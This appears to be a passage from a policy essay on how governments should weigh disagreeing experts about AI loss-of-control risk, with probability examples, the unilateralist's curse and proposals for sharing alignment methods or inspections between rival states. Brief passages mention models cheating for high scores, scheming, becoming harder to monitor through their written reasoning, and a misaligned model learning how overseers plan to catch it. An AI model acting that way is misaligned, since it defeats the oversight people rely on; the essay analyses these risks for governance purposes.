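Shah, who leads work on the safety of artificial general intelligence at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours that he had seen no compelling argument that catastrophic misalignment happens by default, though he considers it plausible enough to spend his career on. He says developers train models on tasks lasting perhaps a week or a month at most, so a model that learned to deceive would most naturally learn to cheat for a high score within that time, which doesn't require taking over the world. Most examples of scheming he has examined look to him like role play,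 or like a model defending values its developers gave it. He also expects many of the problems to show up early enough for researchers to work on them. Shah was speaking only for himself, though he works for a company competing to build frontier AI. The interview is dated 4 December 2025, before the incidents of 2026.

Shah and Hubinger reach different conclusions, but both think that success in aligning present models is weak evidence about models that people can no longer check. They differ mainly about what training on longer tasks will do, and a government could follow part of that dispute by asking its developers how long their training tasks now last. Shah has also made a prediction that a layman can check. His median estimate was that developers could monitor models' written reasoning for another four or five years. Nine months later, OpenAI reported that Astra was harder to monitor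 in this way than Sol. This is well short of a breakdown in monitoring, but it is some evidence against his estimate.

In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) argues that machines are not yet superintelligent and are not trying to take over, nor will they be any time soon. Even if they were both, he writes, someone would still have to explain how they would kill every human, and he has never seen anyone do this well. Marcus is known as a critic of the AI industry's claims, and his reputation would suffer if the boldest of them came true. He still doesn't think governments should trust the companies. He accuses them of hubris, and Antena 3 reports his view that AI could worsen cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation. In *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, Moriarty (2026) reports that Marcus considers self-regulation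 and the White House's safety frameworks insufficient.

### Agreeing about control while disagreeing about extinction

Two experts can disagree enormously about extinction while agreeing about how well developers control their systems. The probability of extinction through a loss of control is a product of three others:

> P(extinction) = P(AI becomes powerful enough) × P(people lose control of it) × P(everyone dies),

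where each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. In an invented example, a pessimist puts them at 80, 30 and 50 percent, which makes 12 percent. A sceptic puts them at 20, 30 and 5 percent, which makes 0.3 percent. The pessimist's figure is 40 times the sceptic's, yet both think there is a 30 percent chance that people would lose control of a sufficiently powerful system. A state deciding whether to trust its developers needs that middle number most, and Marcus's argument is mostly about the other two.

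Much of the public debate is about whether a loss of control over AI would kill everyone. Eric Xing, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, told Scripps News that an AI-designed pathogen would probably not work, because otherwise drug design would be very easy. According to CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), RAND concluded in a report that strict safeguards in nuclear command systems currently prevent AI from causing the use of nuclear weapons. These are good reasons to doubt that a loss of control would kill everyone, but they don't make a loss of control any less likely.

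Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI who is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that claims about extinction must be falsifiable. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* also doubts that anyone has a framework for estimating the probability of such events. Christiano concedes much of this, but the objection applies equally to anyone who puts the risk near zero, because if nobody can calculate the probability, a government has no better basis for believing a low number than a high one.

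Critics also suspect the motives behind the warnings. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on OpenAI's own Frontier Risk Council, told CityNews that doomsday arguments help the companies recruit "certain types of folks", and Marcus thinks they bring in billions from investors. People's opinions about the risk also affect which jobs they take and keep. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone is more likely to go into alignment research, so alignment researchers are probably more worried than neutral experts would be. But an employee who finds the risk intolerable is more likely to leave, as Jacob Coxon did when he resigned from Anthropic in September, so a company's remaining staff may be less worried than those who have left. A government that allows for these biases can't assume that the true risk is lower than the experts say.

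### How much weight to give each expert

The philosopher David Christensen imagines two friends, equally good at arithmetic, who work out their shares of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen thinks both should become much less sure of their answers, even if one of them did the sum correctly.

In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) defends a general version of this, the equal weight view. If you consider an adviser as good a judge as you are, you should give her conclusion the same weight as your own. Otherwise you could persuade yourself that you were the better judge just by counting your disagreements and assuming that she made most of the mistakes. Elga also extends the view to advisers who are better or worse judges than you, who presumably deserve more or less weight.

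In *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence*, Kelly (2010) objects that the equal weight view ignores what the evidence supports. Suppose the evidence supports a 2 percent risk. One expert reads it correctly and says 2 percent, while an equally able colleague misreads it and says 40. The equal weight view would move them both to 21 percent. Kelly thinks the right response depends on the original evidence as well as on the disagreement, so the expert who read it correctly may stay closer to 2 percent. Weatherson points out that the equal weight view is itself a philosophical position. Since able philosophers reject it, its supporters may have to doubt it too.

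Kelly's view is more useful to an expert than to a minister. An expert who has worked through the evidence may be entitled to stand by the result. A minister who hasn't done this can't tell which of two disagreeing experts read the evidence correctly, because both are confident and can give technical reasons. To side with the optimist, he needs a reason other than liking the conclusion, such as the optimist's better record of predictions or fewer ties to the companies. Until a state has good grounds for ranking the experts, it should give their views roughly equal weight.

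When the stakes are high, giving even a little weight to the pessimists matters. Suppose a government will accept at most a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe, and one group of experts puts the chance at 10 percent. If the government gives that group a weight of w, its own estimate must be at least w × 10 percent. To stay within its limit, it can give the group a weight of at most 1 percent, which means being at least 99 percent sure that the group is wrong. That confidence is much harder to justify when the group includes the head of alignment science at a frontier developer and a member of the board committee that oversees safety at another than it would be if the pessimists were cranks.

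The overall estimate also depends on how a government combines its advisers' estimates. If four advisers put the risk at 50, 10, 1 and 0.01 percent, the ordinary average is about 15 percent. Another common method, the geometric average of the odds, gives about 1.8 percent. The first result is about eight times the second, but both are far above 0.1 percent.

### When one developer's mistake is enough

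Developers can also disagree with one another about whether a model is safe to build, and then the most optimistic one may decide for everybody. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) examines groups in which any member can take a step that affects them all. Even if every member means well and judges fairly accurately, the group will take such steps too often, because one member who overestimates the benefits is enough.

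Suppose that five developers are each deciding whether to train a certain model, and that training it would in truth be a mistake. Each has an independent 16 percent chance of misjudging it as safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is

> 1 − (1 − 0.16)⁵ ≈ 0.58.

Each developer gets the answer right 84 percent of the time, but more often than not at least one still trains the dangerous model. Any developer that trains it has necessarily made the mistake, so a government that looked only at the average quality of its developers' judgement would be too confident.

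A developer that is alone in thinking a model safe should treat the others' disagreement as evidence against its own view. Suppose developers judge both safe and dangerous models correctly 84 percent of the time, and a model is as likely to be safe as dangerous before anyone judges it. If one developer then thinks it safe and four think it dangerous, the odds are about 145 to 1 that it is dangerous.

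Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that members of such a group become less willing to act alone, until the group no longer acts too often. In the example, each developer would have to reduce its own chance of error to about 3.4 percent to bring the joint chance back down to 16 percent. The developers could instead agree to be bound by a vote.

| Rule | Chance of training the model if it is dangerous | Chance of training the model if it is safe |
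|---|---|---|
| Any one developer may go ahead | 58% | Over 99.9% |
| Three of the five must agree | 3% | 97% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 42% |

Majority voting removes most of the danger and blocks few good models, while giving every developer a veto would block more than half of them. These figures assume that the developers err independently. If they were always wrong together, the chance that someone trains the dangerous model would fall from 58 to 16 percent, but a vote would be no more reliable than one developer's judgment.

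States are in the same position. If the United States and China each decide alone whether their developers can safely build a system, only one of them has to be too trusting for it to be built. No vote binds them both, so each has some reason to care how carefully the other judges the risk.

### The symmetry test

A government can check its own judgement by asking whether the same evidence would satisfy it if it came from a rival's developers. Suppose Alibaba reported about itself and its newest model what is true of OpenAI and Astra: the model misbehaved seriously in about one in 1,600 simulated tasks, outside testers had three days and couldn't tell whether it was aligned, and the company could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. Washington would hardly conclude that Alibaba had everything under control.

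The test doesn't require a state to trust everyone equally. Some reasons for trusting its own developers more are good ones.

| Reason for trusting one's own developers more | Whether it is a good reason |
|---|---|
| Officials can inspect internal models and question engineers | Yes, if they do so |
| The state can order a company to stop training | Yes, if the order would come in time |
| Officials know the executives and find them sensible | Hardly, since a sensible executive can be wrong about a model |
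| The country has the best scientists | Only if their skill has gone into control as well as capability |
| The companies would never use AI against their own country | No, because this concerns how they would use a system they control |

Bayes's rule shows why a state that can inspect its own companies but not its rival's can be justified in drawing different conclusions from identical safety cases. In an earlier invented example, companies could produce a reassuring safety case for 95 percent of the models they control and 70 percent of those they don't, so the case multiplied the odds of control by only about 1.4. If inspectors exposed most of the false cases, so that companies could produce one for only 20 percent of the models they don't control, the same document would multiply the odds by 4.75. Familiarity and pride don't justify different conclusions, because they don't make false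 safety cases easier to expose.

This helps the US government less than officials might hope. It has few powers to inspect American developers without their consent, and it gets no evidence from any power it has not used. The Chinese government has wider legal access to its own companies, but its officials mostly examine the outputs of public models. Neither government can yet justify much extra confidence on the grounds that the table lists as good.

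If American inspectors found strong but secret evidence that a model was under control, the United States might be justified in feeling confident, but China would have no more reason for confidence than before. Evidence that the other state can check is therefore worth more to both than equally strong evidence that one of them has to keep secret.

### What a state should do if its confidence fails

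Too much trust in one's own developers can prevent an agreement that would make both sides safer. Suppose each of two countries' developers has an independent 10 percent chance of causing a global catastrophe. If both go ahead, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 19 percent. If one country stops, it falls to 10 percent. But suppose each government estimates the risk from its own developers at 0.1 percent and the risk from its rival's at 10 percent. Each then thinks that stopping its own developers would lower the total risk by only about 0.09 percentage points, when it would actually lower it by nine percentage points. Each government will therefore demand that the other stop but see little reason to stop its own developers.

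A government that gives up this belief has a reason to restrain its own developers even before anyone signs an agreement. Christiano would slow AI development now, until governments and companies have the security, governance and risk management to slow it sharply later. Gaydio reports that Darren Jones, former chief secretary to the British politician Keir Starmer, cited Hubinger's warning in September when calling for a new multinational treaty on AI.

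The chance that a rival might be worse can be a reason for a state to go ahead even if it doesn't trust its own developers. But officials also need evidence that the rival is careless, because those who overrate their own companies out of pride may underrate foreign ones for the same reason.

A harder problem is that two governments may both doubt their developers enough to want to stop a dangerous training run, yet neither may be able to tell whether the other has stopped. A state that halted its developers because its rival promised to do the same could lose its lead and still face the danger. Doubt about its developers gives a state reason to fund better ways of checking, but until those exist it may have to settle for steps that are useful even if the rival cheats.

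Sharing alignment methods could be one such step. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, a post on an AI safety forum, proposes that states publish their alignment code, training procedures and tests while keeping their methods for building more capable models secret. A rival that used the published methods would be less likely to lose control of its AI, which would benefit everyone. The post claims that publishing would involve no strategic loss, but it also acknowledges that some methods improve both alignment and capability, so states might have to leave out details or accept a small loss.

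Sharing safety methods also carries risks. Shah says researchers once wanted to train models on alignment papers so that the models could help with the research, but many would now rather leave such papers out, partly because a misaligned model could learn how its overseers plan to catch it. States might do better to share the details of monitoring with a rival's safety staff in confidence than to publish them. Even then, better control would make the rival's most powerful systems more useful to it, including against the state that shared the methods. Sharing is still attractive if the main danger is an accident, but less so if the main danger is how the rival would use a working system.

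The post also proposes mutual inspection on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. It argues that adversaries will accept inspectors if both would rather nobody had unsafe systems than everybody did. However, a state that is sure its own systems are safe thinks there is a third possibility, in which it can go ahead safely while others can't, so it has less to gain from letting inspectors in.

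Inspections would take years to negotiate and test. Wiblin reports that Shah expects AI to speed up safety research about as much as capabilities research, but not governance in the same way. If Shah is right, a government that starts work on verification only after losing confidence in its developers may need an agreement long before anyone can check compliance with it.
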